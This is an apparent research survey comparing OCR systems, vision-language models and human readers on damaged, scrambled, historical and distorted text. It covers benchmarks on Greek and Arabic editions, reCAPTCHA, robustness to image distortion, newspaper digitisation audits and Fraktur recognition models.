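| Nougat | 96.8% | 37.9% | 58.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |

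PaddleOCR-v5 is a pipeline, while the others go from image to text in one system. Liang and colleagues conclude that pipelines are more robust, but only one example supports this. The only other pipeline they tested, MinerU, scored below 10% even on natural text because it treated the whole page as one text box. MonkeyOCR-3B also lost much less than its peers, so performance need not collapse when one system does the whole task.

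The drops may overstate how many letters were misread. If precision counts whole words, a recogniser that misreads 8% of letters independently gets only 61% of six-letter strings right, so the Base mode's 61.7% could correspond to a CER of about 8%. The strings also mix capitals and small letters at random, so only size distinguishes o from O or w from W. PaddleOCR-v5's score shows that most of the strings were still legible.

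### A few odd words on an ordinary page

Few documents consist of random letters, but many contain typing errors, product codes and rare names. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered only about 5% of the characters on each page and left the rest as natural text. They scrambled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped in look-alike letters ("stsndord"), or replaced every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"). The test has 1,455 sharply rendered pages in English, Chinese and Korean. For English, these are the increases in WER over the unaltered pages, in percentage points:

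| System | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Tesseract | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Most of the VLMs lost more than Tesseract, but Gemini-3-Flash did at least as well, so a VLM can evidently copy misspelled words faithfully. These figures exclude pages on which a system failed outright in any version, such as by refusing or looping, which removed 44 of the 500 English pages for Gemini-3-Flash.

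Lee and colleagues then examined the systems' errors on scrambled words. In 59% of olmOCR-2's errors and 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's, the system wrote the original, correctly spelled word. Tesseract and Gemini-3-Flash never did this. Another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, restored up to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Scrambling the inside of a four-letter word can only swap two letters, so the result stays close to the original. The words Qwen3-VL-4B restored were those whose internal representation stayed close to that of the correct spelling.

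When Lee and colleagues scrambled some of the words, errors also increased on the words they left unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose to 7.3 times its normal level, compared with at most 2.7 times for Tesseract and another traditional system. One odd word may disturb later ones because a VLM uses its earlier output to predict what comes next.

Models can show the same behaviour with photographs of signs. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models they tested still answered with the original words. On their benchmark of 1,730 images, which has many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words, GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and people scored 96.8. Many of the images also have low contrast, hidden letters or unusual fonts, so language accounts for only part of that gap.

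Liu and colleagues traced some of the errors to attention, the weights that set how much each layer of a network draws on each part of its input. In two models, layers that gave more weight to the area containing the text tended to favour the wrong answer less (correlations between −0.68 and −0.80). Blending a little of the best-focused layer into the final one raised their benchmark scores by 4.1 and 5.5 points. A third model, which was generally weaker at reading text, gained only 0.6 points.

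### Greek and Arabic editions

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested OCR on scans of 90 pages from 30 Ancient Greek editions and 3,197 lines from 15 Arabic books. In a separate test on clean rendered text, they shuffled the letters within each sentence but kept the word lengths. The table gives the median CER on the scans and the median increase in CER, in points, from shuffling.

| Recogniser | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Shuffled Greek | Shuffled Arabic |
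|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | +6.1 | +5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | +12.6 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | +16.9 | +10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | +17.1 | +11.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | +12.6 | +23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | +42.5 | +26.2 |

On the scans, training data mattered more than design. Kraken and Tesseract are both line recognisers, but in Arabic Kraken had the lowest error rate and Tesseract the highest. Kraken had been trained on similar books, while Tesseract had been trained mainly on generated or modern print. Most of the vision-language models fell between the two.

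Systems with the same error rate can also distribute their errors differently across lines. Kraken and LightOnOCR both had an error rate of 4.1% in Greek, but Kraken read 53% of the lines perfectly and LightOnOCR only 27%, so an editor would have fewer lines to correct in Kraken's output.

The VLMs were also more prone to plausible-word substitution, in which the output replaces a word on the page with a different real word. A spelling checker does not catch such errors. In Arabic, 45% of the words the VLMs misread came out as real words, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract. In Greek, the shares were 27% for the VLMs, 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract, although LightOnOCR's share was slightly below Kraken's. Line recognisers also make these errors, presumably when a single wrong letter happens to produce a real word.

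Shuffling letters raised the error rate of every VLM more than that of any line recogniser. Shuffling whole words while leaving their spelling intact had little effect, adding at most 1.7 points to any VLM's error rate. DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode likewise handled absurd English words well but swapped letters less well. When the image is sharp, these models seem to rely much more on the spelling of words than on the sense of the sentence.

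### Did the image contribute to the wrong word?

A real but wrong word may be a guess, or it may be an honest misreading of a smudge. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a measure called image gain. The model goes through its own transcription twice, once with the image and once without, and the researchers compare the probability it gives each token:

image gain = log p(token | image, prompt, earlier text) − log p(token | prompt, earlier text)

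With natural logarithms, a gain of 0 means that the image made no difference, and 0.69 means that it doubled the token's probability.

In Greek, the results differed between models. When olmOCR-2 substituted a whole word, the median gain was 0.17, meaning the image had made the wrong word only about a fifth more probable, so these errors look like guesses. When it got only an accent wrong, the median was 1.40, roughly a fourfold increase. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse, with medians of 1.97 for whole words and 1.30 for accents, so the image had made the wrong word much more probable. The smaller Qwen model showed no clear difference. In Arabic, whole-word errors had the lower gain in all three models.

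The same visible error can therefore have different causes in different models and languages. A low gain does not mean that a token is wrong. Correct Greek tokens had median gains between 0.45 and 1.12, because much correct text is also easy to predict.

If guessing were the main problem, giving the image more weight should help. M3ID does this by lowering the score of tokens that the model would have predicted without any image. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is similar but makes the comparison with a heavily noised copy of the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried having a language model correct the output without seeing the page, and blocking every token outside the target script. These are the changes in median CER, in points, where a negative number is an improvement:

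| Remedy | Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| VCD | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Correction from text alone | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |
| Target script only | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

M3ID improved results in Greek but made them worse in Arabic. This is the opposite of what one would expect from image gain, since whole-word errors looked more like guesses in Arabic. One possible reason is that the models read whole pages in Greek but single lines in Arabic, so they had less earlier text to draw on in Arabic, though the experiment doesn't test this.

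The number of usable tokens partly explains the effect of the script restriction. Qwen3-VL-2B was left with 769 tokens for Greek and 4,197 for Arabic, so it had to spell Greek out in small, unfamiliar pieces. DeepSeek-OCR was an exception, as its error rate rose by 12 points in Greek and 79 in Arabic, although its Arabic mask kept about the same share of its vocabulary as the other models' masks did.

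Correction without the image is risky when the text is already good. It improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek, with the largest gain for Tesseract, but worsened the output of six of the seven in Arabic. Kraken started with the lowest Arabic error rate, a median of 3.1%, and correction added 4.5 percentage points.

### New handwriting and new text

When a recogniser moves to a new collection, both the letter shapes and the text change. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025) tried to estimate how much each change contributes to the errors. They trained eight handwriting recognisers on each of seven collections and tested them on the other six, for 336 combinations in five languages. On new pages from the training collection, the average character error rate (CER) ranged from 5% to 10% across the recognisers.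 On other collections it ranged from 37% to 54%, even when counting only the most helpful training collection for each test.

They measured textual difference by comparing how often runs of one to five characters occur in two collections. To measure visual difference, they trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) on one collection and recorded how badly it rebuilt images from the other. A factor analysis then grouped these and other measurements into four factors. The textual factor correlated with error on new collections at 0.62, and the visual factor at −0.3.

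The second figure is a negative correlation, which means that collections that looked more different had slightly fewer errors. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza instead take it as a sign that visual difference does modest harm. The autoencoder may be responding to paper and ink more than to letter shapes, in which case the study is weak evidence of how much unfamiliar shapes matter.

The textual result has a similar weakness, because a collection in another language usually also comes from different writers and a different century. A further experiment separated language from handwriting better by using generated handwriting, with text in five languages rendered in the same 4,000 fonts. Training on the test collection's language rather than another lowered errors by about 25% in recognisers that use their own earlier output and 19% in those that use CTC. Most of the errors remained even with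 the right language, so unfamiliar handwriting probably still caused a large share of them.

### When expectations help

Random strings remove the help of language, but training sets also rarely contain them, so a recogniser could read them badly even if it doesn't use language to guess. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect sensitivity to unfamiliar letter sequences, and the line recognisers in their test also got worse. On Lee and colleagues' Korean pages, random characters raised Tesseract's WER by 3.6 points, more than they raised any VLM's.

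Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for how often olmOCR-2 restored the original spelling. Random strings also did less harm than scrambled words on the English pages, although they look less like English. This is partly because Lee and colleagues altered fewer words with random letters (4.1% against 7.3%). But with random strings, olmOCR-2's loss fell by 78%, far more than the number of altered words did. Unlike a scrambled word, a random string such as "xkpmewqi" has no obvious correction.

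Expectations about which words will appear are also useful when the image is poor. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, training on the word list instead of random strings raised the attention decoder's accuracy on listed words by 10.5 points in clear photographs and by 25 points, from 57.0% to 82.3%, in street photographs distorted by a sharp viewing angle. A system that reads damaged forms with a limited set of possible answers should use these expectations.

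Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found a similar advantage on 175 noisy microfilm pages, mostly typewritten, from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best VLM, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional system, DocTR. But Qwen's mean CER was slightly higher, at 11.2% compared with 10.2%, because it made large errors on a few pages. Better vision and broader training may explain some of the VLM's lead in median CER, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of language.

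The VLMs also changed text despite instructions to preserve the spelling and invent nothing. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" (*abejas*, "bees") but left "permamentes" (*permanentes*) uncorrected. Some VLMs substituted fluent words that changed the meaning. Gardella and colleagues consider names and dates especially vulnerable because they are hard to infer from context. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a six-letter name with another of the same length adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the CER, but in an archive that investigators use to identify victims, the error can point them to the wrong person.

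## People and machines reading the same hard text

When a recogniser misreads a damaged word, showing the same image to people can help determine whether the damage or the recogniser caused the error. If people can read the word, the failure is not explained by the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve. If they can't, the cause remains unclear, because people are not perfect readers either.

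### Words that OCR programs could not read

The largest test of this kind was a by-product of CAPTCHAs (Completely Automated Public Turing tests to tell Computers and Humans Apart), puzzles meant to keep automated programs out of websites, usually by asking visitors to type distorted random letters. In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) replaced the letters with words that OCR had failed to read in old books and newspapers.

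Two OCR programs first read each page. If they disagreed about a word, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the system distorted it further and showed it to visitors next to a control word with a known answer. Anyone who typed the control word correctly probably typed the other one correctly too. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and the system accepted an answer once it had 2.5 votes. Two people were enough for 68% of the words. If six people gave up on a word before the system had accepted an answer, it discarded the word as unreadable.

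To check the results, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles printed between 1860 and 1970, 24,080 words in all. A standard OCR program got 3,976 words wrong (16.5%), and reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong (0.9%). The professionals' transcription contained 189 errors, which the researchers corrected before scoring.

Both OCR programs misread the same 7.3% of the words, or about 1,760. Even if all 216 of reCAPTCHA's errors were among these words, it got at least 88% of them right, and almost all of those answers must have come from people. People could therefore read most of the words that both programs got wrong, even though they saw each word without its sentence and with extra distortion.

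The 0.9% is the error rate of a voting system with some automatic corrections, so it is a poor measure of how well one person reads. Individual visitors passed 96.1% of the time. Even that figure overstates how well people read hard text, because a word could become a control word only if both programs had misread it and three people had already agreed on it.

Choosing test images by where people or machines fail can create or reverse a gap between them. In an experiment described in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last crop, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points and the machines' by 14. When the researchers chose the crops by a machine's failures instead, the machine's accuracy fell more.

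The visitors also used their knowledge of English. They got 93.7% of four-letter control words right and 96.7% of seven-letter ones. If they had read each letter independently, the four-letter result would imply only about 89% for seven-letter words. Longer words were easier because their spelling gives more clues, and the advantage was smaller in countries where English is not the native language. A correct human reading therefore shows that the image was sufficient for someone who knows the language, but some letters may not have been legible on their own.

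### Distorted text stops keeping machines out

In 2008, programs that could solve some other CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time failed on every reCAPTCHA puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues thought this was because artificial distortions come from a narrow range that a program can learn from examples, while ageing and scanning distort print in more varied ways.

In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues trained a network on millions of reCAPTCHA images. It read 99.8% of the puzzles in the hardest category correctly, and they concluded that distorted text alone was no longer much use for telling people from machines. They describe this text as synthetic, so the result does not show that the network could have read the faded newsprint reCAPTCHA used in 2008. The result fits von Ahn and colleagues'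 explanation that a program can learn a limited range of distortions from enough examples.

Distorted text was still the most popular kind of CAPTCHA in 2021, according to the survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021). By then people may have been worse at reading it than machines. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) reports that people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50–84% of the time, and cites earlier research in which bots were right 99.8% of the time in under a second. The human accuracy figure measures how often participants agreed with one another, so typing mistakes lower it, and the bots may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

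Goodfellow and colleagues also compared their network with the people who transcribe house numbers for Google's maps. These operators are about 98% accurate, and the network read 96.0% of the numbers in a public collection correctly. On a larger internal collection it read 91% correctly, but the operators had seen larger images. The automatic cropping sometimes cut off a digit, so the network could not read the whole number.

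### New fonts, overlapping letters and small print

Psychophysics measures how perception responds to controlled changes in what people see or hear. In *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models*, Siddiqui, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) used its methods to test two text-reading networks, Shi and colleagues' CTC design and one with an attention decoder. For comparison with people, they relied on older experiments instead of running their own. In those experiments, reading speed varied by only a few percent across popular fonts and over a wide range of text sizes, and people could read words with the bottom half covered.

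The networks learned from about 16,000 English words, shown in white on black and usually in Courier. Siddiqui and colleagues trained them on one kind of image at a time and tested them on all the others. Both networks failed on new fonts, even after training on three. They coped with much less covering than people do. Like people, they tolerated about 1.5 times as much covering from the bottom of a word as from the top. Symbols such as # and & around the word caused trouble only for the attention network, which read "model" as "ode" after training on such images.

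People appear far better than the networks at reading new fonts, but the comparison is uneven. The two networks had been trained on only one to five fonts, while adults have been reading for years. The human experiments measured speed, while the network tests measured accuracy on images only 11 pixels high. People may also work out an unfamiliar letter by comparing it with others, which is closer to glyph matching than to what these networks do.

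In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang and colleagues tested people and machines on the same text, using images that were probably new to both. They printed the first half of each eight-letter English word in red and the second half over it in green, so that "hard" and "ware", for example, occupied the same space. They also cut up the characters of four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. Ten native readers identified everything. The best model got 5% of the idioms exactly right, and the best result on the English words was about 20%.

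No model read "hardware", but the models read "keyboard" in 56% of attempts. People found neither kind of word harder. They had a perfect score, so the letters could be recovered, but the models may have had poor instructions. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", but the researchers had not made the images that way. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier, and none had been trained on such text.

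A better-trained machine can sometimes show, without any human readers, that the information was in the image. For *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), people filmed packaging, books and other objects while walking backwards, so that the close-up frames supplied the correct text for the distant ones. Current VLMs began to lose accuracy when the text was about 20 pixels high. On clean, computer-generated eye charts, most of them read at least 90% of the characters down to about 5 pixels. Small size alone is therefore not the main problem in the videos, where blur, noise and compression also affect the text.

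Tang and Shin then trained two small VLMs on 6,734 of the video frames. On text of 20 pixels or less, their scores for finding the right words rose by 14.2 and 9.9 points. Some of this gain could come from better guessing, since the correct answer for a distant frame may include words that are no longer visible. But both models also improved by about 7 points on the smallest print in the eye charts, where guessing from language should help less, and they added fewer words that were not on the object. At least part of the original failure was therefore due to the models rather than the images.

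### Noise that looks much the same to people

Most direct comparisons of people and networks on damaged images use photographs of objects, so they are only indirect evidence about reading. Their advantage is that experimenters can control exactly what the network has learned. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues altered photographs in twelve ways and collected 82,880 human answers. Viewers saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle.

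Three standard networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better on every other change, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, one of them labelled almost every image a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on damaged images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but this skill often didn't carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels pure black or pure white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one did little better than chance on the other.

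Training on more kinds of damage barely helped with a kind that was not in the training. A network that did well on all eight kinds of image it was trained on got only 11–14% right on the type of noise left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The experiment does not establish why, but the two kinds of noise call for different strategies. If salt-and-pepper noise replaces half the pixels, the other half are still correct, so a network can learn to ignore pure black and white. Uniform noise changes every pixel, so ignoring black and white does not remove it. Training on one kind of noise does not require a network to learn a method that works for both.

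Training on one kind of damage sometimes helps a recogniser read text with another. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, adding salt-and-pepper noise to the training images improved the reading of partly covered words by roughly 18%, perhaps because both kinds of damage remove parts of letters. Even so, it is risky to assume that a recogniser trained on one simulation of bad scanning will cope with another.

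### What larger training sets changed

The networks in the 2018 study were trained on at most about a million photographs. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. The size of the training set had the largest effect, and standard designs trained on more images outperformed a newer design trained on fewer.

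People again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, to limit repeated processing in the brain, and might have done better with more time. More fundamentally, the distortions may not have been new to the models, because a very large collection of web images already contains blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web and gave 19 people 2.5 seconds to look at each image. They also retrained one large model on the new distortions to find out how much information the images still contained. The table gives that model's accuracy before and after retraining, and compares the best of 58 models with the best person.

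| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image patches stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model ahead |
| Mosaic made of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model ahead |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model ahead |

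Large training sets seem to help even with unfamiliar damage. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models somewhat, but hardly enough to explain their large leads. The gains from retraining show that the original model had missed much usable information. Some of that information may be something people would not use, such as background pixels that tend to appear with a certain object.

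### Different mistakes

Two readers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two readers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An error consistency of 1 means two readers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time would agree by chance on 90.5% of images, where agreeing means both are right or both are wrong. If they actually agree on 95%, their error consistency is about 0.47.

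In 2021, most models made similar mistakes even when their designs had little in common, and those mistakes differed from people's. Training on more data made the models' errors more human-like on sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, but not on the 12 image sets where models had become more accurate than people. Li and colleagues found scores between 0 and 0.4 for people and models on their new distortions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also reports that people's errors overlap more with each other than with almost any model's, and that people's accuracy varies less across distortions.

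*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found, as Cheng and colleagues did, that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for VLMs. Mild glass blur lowered the models' accuracy on questions about images by about 8 points on average, often more than changes to colour or brightness that looked much worse.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a second recogniser can help. In von Ahn and colleagues' study, 7.3% of the words were misread by both OCR programs. If each program had misread 16.5% of the words independently of the other, both would have been wrong on only 2.7%. Words that are harder for everyone explain part of the overlap, but people could still read most of the words that both programs got wrong.

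## Error rates measured on scanned books and newspapers

To measure errors in a collection of two million newspaper pages, a library's staff can only take a sample, type out the correct text and count the recogniser's mistakes. The count shows how often the recogniser fails on material that people want to read, but it gives only indirect evidence of the cause, because age, damage, layout and type all vary from page to page.

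### The Nevada tests of the 1990s

The Information Science Research Institute (ISRI) at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested OCR systems every year in the early 1990s. Its first test used 132 pages from a US Department of Energy collection of scientific and technical documents. *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) describes a much larger test, in which eight systems read more than 1,500 pages of business letters, energy documents, magazines and newspapers. Four typists entered each passage independently, and the researchers reconciled the four versions to get a reliable text to score the systems against.

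They also marked the text regions by hand, so the main results do not include layout mistakes, and they left out text that people could not read. A reader who knew the language could therefore have avoided most of the remaining errors.

Rice and colleagues then sorted the pages of each sample by the systems' median accuracy on each page and divided them into five groups of about equal size. The worst fifth contained about 50–60% of the errors in most samples, and 70–80% in the energy documents.

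"Page quality" in this test means how accurately the systems read a page, so sorting pages by quality would concentrate some errors in the worst group even if all pages were equally hard. The effect would be small, because with an average of 40 independent errors per page, chance would put only about 24% of the errors in the worst fifth of pages.

Croft, Harding and colleagues give figures for 460 pages of energy documents from an earlier ISRI test in *An Evaluation of Information Retrieval Accuracy with Simulated OCR Output*. The table shows the share of words that the best and worst systems got wrong.

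| Page group | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 14.5% |
| 5 (hardest) | 11.7% | 37.9% |

The two systems' error rates differed by about one percentage point on the easiest pages and 26 points on the hardest. A buyer who tested them only on clean pages would have seen little reason to pay more for the better one.

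Rice and colleagues found broken and touching characters in every sample from the hardest pages. They also found letterheads in decorative type, creases across whole lines, difficult tables, shaded backgrounds, and specks where ink showed through newsprint. Decorative type and physical damage such as creases both put pages in this group, so the group's error rate cannot show how much each contributed.

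Rescanning the same pages at different resolutions gave clearer evidence, because it changed the image but not the text or type. Lowering the resolution from 300 to 200 dots per inch raised the number of errors by about 50% for letters and energy documents, 75% for magazines and English newspapers, and 200% for Spanish newspapers. Raising it from 300 to 400 brought little or no benefit.

The systems made 5–15% fewer errors on fine-mode faxes than on the 200-dot scans, even though the two have essentially the same resolution. The fax machine produced darker images with fewer broken letters, as a better threshold between black and white would.

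The pages from the 1995 test stayed in use long afterwards. Tesseract's developers provide scripts that run parts of the test, so users can check an installation and compare versions.

### Two audits of digitised newspapers

By 2009, national libraries were digitising millions of newspaper pages and wanted to know how accurate the text was. Holley (2009), in *How Good Can It Get?*, reports that OCR software gave character confidence scores from 71% to 98.02% for 45 pages chosen to represent the National Library of Australia's newspapers of 1803–1954. These scores don't measure accuracy, because nobody had compared the output with a correct text.

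Holley explains that OCR contractors often treat confidence and accuracy as the same thing because checking large amounts of text by hand is too expensive. The guide *OCR and its problems* quotes a warning that one such predicted score "certainly does not align with a human reader's assessment" of the page. Holley published bands for good, average and poor OCR, but libraries and contractors had not agreed whether the percentages referred to characters or words.

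Counts of particular misreadings are easier to interpret. "Tlie" appeared for "the" in one of every eight Australian articles, and 30,000 articles contained "Sydnoy".

Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009) compared OCR output with correct text in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*. They sampled about 1% of the British Library's two million pages of nineteenth-century newspapers, took two 100-word passages from each page, and had typists enter each passage twice. They also report results for the Burney Collection of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century newspapers. The table shows the share of each item that the software got wrong.

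| Item | Nineteenth-century newspapers | Burney Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 16.4% | 24.4% |
| All words | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| Words other than common ones such as "the" | 31.6% | 51.6% |
| The same, beginning with a capital | 36.6% | 52.6% |
| Numbers | 35.9% | 40.7% |

The true error rates were probably higher, because Tanner and colleagues chose some of the clearest passages on each page to find the best accuracy a reader could hope for.

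Capitalised words, which include most names, were recognised least accurately in both collections, and people often search for names. Tanner and colleagues suggest that less common words are harder to recognise because they tend to be longer and may be missing from the software's dictionary.

The software got 16.4% of characters wrong but only 22% of words. If character errors were independent, they would have spoiled 59% of five-letter words, so most errors must have fallen in a minority of words. If those words were of average length, about three-quarters of their characters were wrong, which means many of those words were probably missing or unrecognisable. The dictionary may have added to this clustering by correcting words with a single wrong letter. Even so, the pattern looks more like the result of torn, faded or missing text than of consistent confusion between two letters.

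Even if the software misread every long s, those errors would account for at most a quarter of the 24.4% character error rate in the Burney Collection. The letter s makes up only about 6% of English text, and printers used the ordinary form at the ends of words. The effect on words could still be large, and Tanner and colleagues blame the long s for much of the difficulty of searching the collection.

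The effect of these errors on searching depends on whether they affect every occurrence of a word. Tanner and colleagues expect a search engine that tolerates misspellings to work well when word accuracy is above 80%, because important words usually occur more than once in an article. Rice and colleagues point out that the same problem may affect every occurrence. For example, a recogniser that misreads the font's S could miss "Sydney" every time.

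Croft and colleagues simulated the effect of OCR errors on searches by deleting words from text databases at the ISRI error rates. With the best system's rates, precision fell by 0.4% for long legal documents and 9.1% for short ones. Because the simulation deleted words at random within each page group, it left out the repeated mistakes that an unfamiliar font would cause.

Scanning in greyscale instead of black and white may reduce errors on one collection but not on another. In the ISRI test, greyscale images usually gave 10–40% fewer errors, though one of the two systems tested did worse with them on English newspapers. In Holley's comparison of newspapers scanned from microfilm, average-quality pages scored 94.0% in greyscale and 93.8% in black and white. The library decided that the difference did not justify the cost. It also decided against training the software on the newspapers'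 typefaces because that would have taken too long.

### When a model for one book reads another

German printers used blackletter type, of which Fraktur is the best-known style, well into the twentieth century. Its strokes are angular and broken. Holley still listed these gothic fonts among the unsolved problems in 2009, but line recognisers changed this within a few years.

*OCR of historical printings with an application to building diachronic corpora* (Springmann and Lüdeling, 2016) reports that Breuel and colleagues (2013) achieved accuracies above 98.5% on Fraktur and roman type from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Breuel and colleagues trained a line recogniser called OCRopus on images generated from many computer fonts. This method works less well for earlier books because the first printers made their own type, so the typefaces vary far more and few computer fonts resemble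 them.

Springmann and Lüdeling therefore trained OCRopus on scans of real pages. They used 20 German blackletter books, mostly about plants and medicine, printed between 1487 and 1870. For each book, they trained a separate model on 90% of about 30 transcribed pages and tested it on the rest. They then ran every model on all the other books. The table gives the CER for five of the books, with each model's CER on its own book in bold.

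| Book | 1487 model | 1557 model | 1609 model | 1764 model | 1870 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garten der Gesunthait*, 1487 | **3.5%** | 20.7% | 27.4% | 33.4% | 45.3% |
| *Wie sich meniglich*, 1557 | 10.0% | **0.8%** | 23.3% | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| *Kräutterbuch*, 1609 | 16.9% | 16.7% | **1.3%** | 19.7% | 32.0% |
| *Einleitung zu der Kräuterkenntniß*, 1764 | 17.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% | **0.4%** | 11.6% |
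| *Deutsche Pflanzennamen*, 1870 | 28.7% | 30.1% | 20.2% | 13.4% | **1.6%** |

Over all 20 books, the average character error rate was about 2% with a model trained on the same book and about 19% with a model trained on another book. In the worst case, the model trained on the 1870 book got 53.6% of the characters wrong in a book from 1532.

The 1870 model did much worse on the 1487 book than the 1487 model did on the 1870 book. One likely reason is that early printers used abbreviation signs, such as a mark over a letter to show a missing n. A model can output only characters that appeared in its training text, so one trained on a book without these signs gets every one of them wrong.

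A model trained on a book has already learned its type, so most of the remaining errors on that book should come from the condition of the page and the quality of the scan. The extra errors made by a model trained on another book should come mainly from the difference in type. This comparison separates the effect of type from that of page and scan quality better than an average over a newspaper archive can, but only partly, because each model has also learned its book's spelling, word spacing and image contrast.

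The scans of a book from 1675 lacked contrast, and the model trained on it had a CER of 5.4% on that book, the highest of the 20. The same model had a CER of only 2.8% on the 1764 book and 3.5% on one from 1774, both in similar type. It had learned the letters well enough, so the poor scans seem to have caused many of its errors on the 1675 book.

These results also cast doubt on age as an explanation. Tanner and colleagues wrote that print from before 1900 would be "fortunate to exceed 85% accuracy". With Springmann and Lüdeling's own models, the five books printed before 1560 had an average CER of 1.6%, compared with 2.7% for the eleven printed from 1588 to 1735. Springmann and Lüdeling found no correlation between accuracy and printing date. They conclude that commercial programs do worse on older books because older type is less like the fonts the programs have learned.

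Retraining the model for the 1557 book on a better scan of the same copy raised its accuracy from 95% to 99%.

### Training on many books, then on a few lines

A library cannot transcribe 30 pages of every book it owns, so Springmann and Lüdeling also trained two mixed models on ten books each and tested each model on the other ten. The CERs were 4.2% and 5.7%, compared with 19% for models trained on a single other book. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 50 to 200 fonts, adding typefaces also added training lines, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. The two earliest books in the test remained the hardest, with more than 10% of characters wrong.

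The mixed models got 16.8% and 23.9% of words wrong, compared with about 9% for the models trained on single books. These rates are close to what independent character errors would produce, so the character errors must have been spread out, often with only one in a misread word, unlike those in the British Library's newspapers. Roughly half were substitutions such as e for c, and the rest were missing or extra characters, most often spaces. Early printers varied the gaps between words to fill each line, which makes a narrow space easy to miss.

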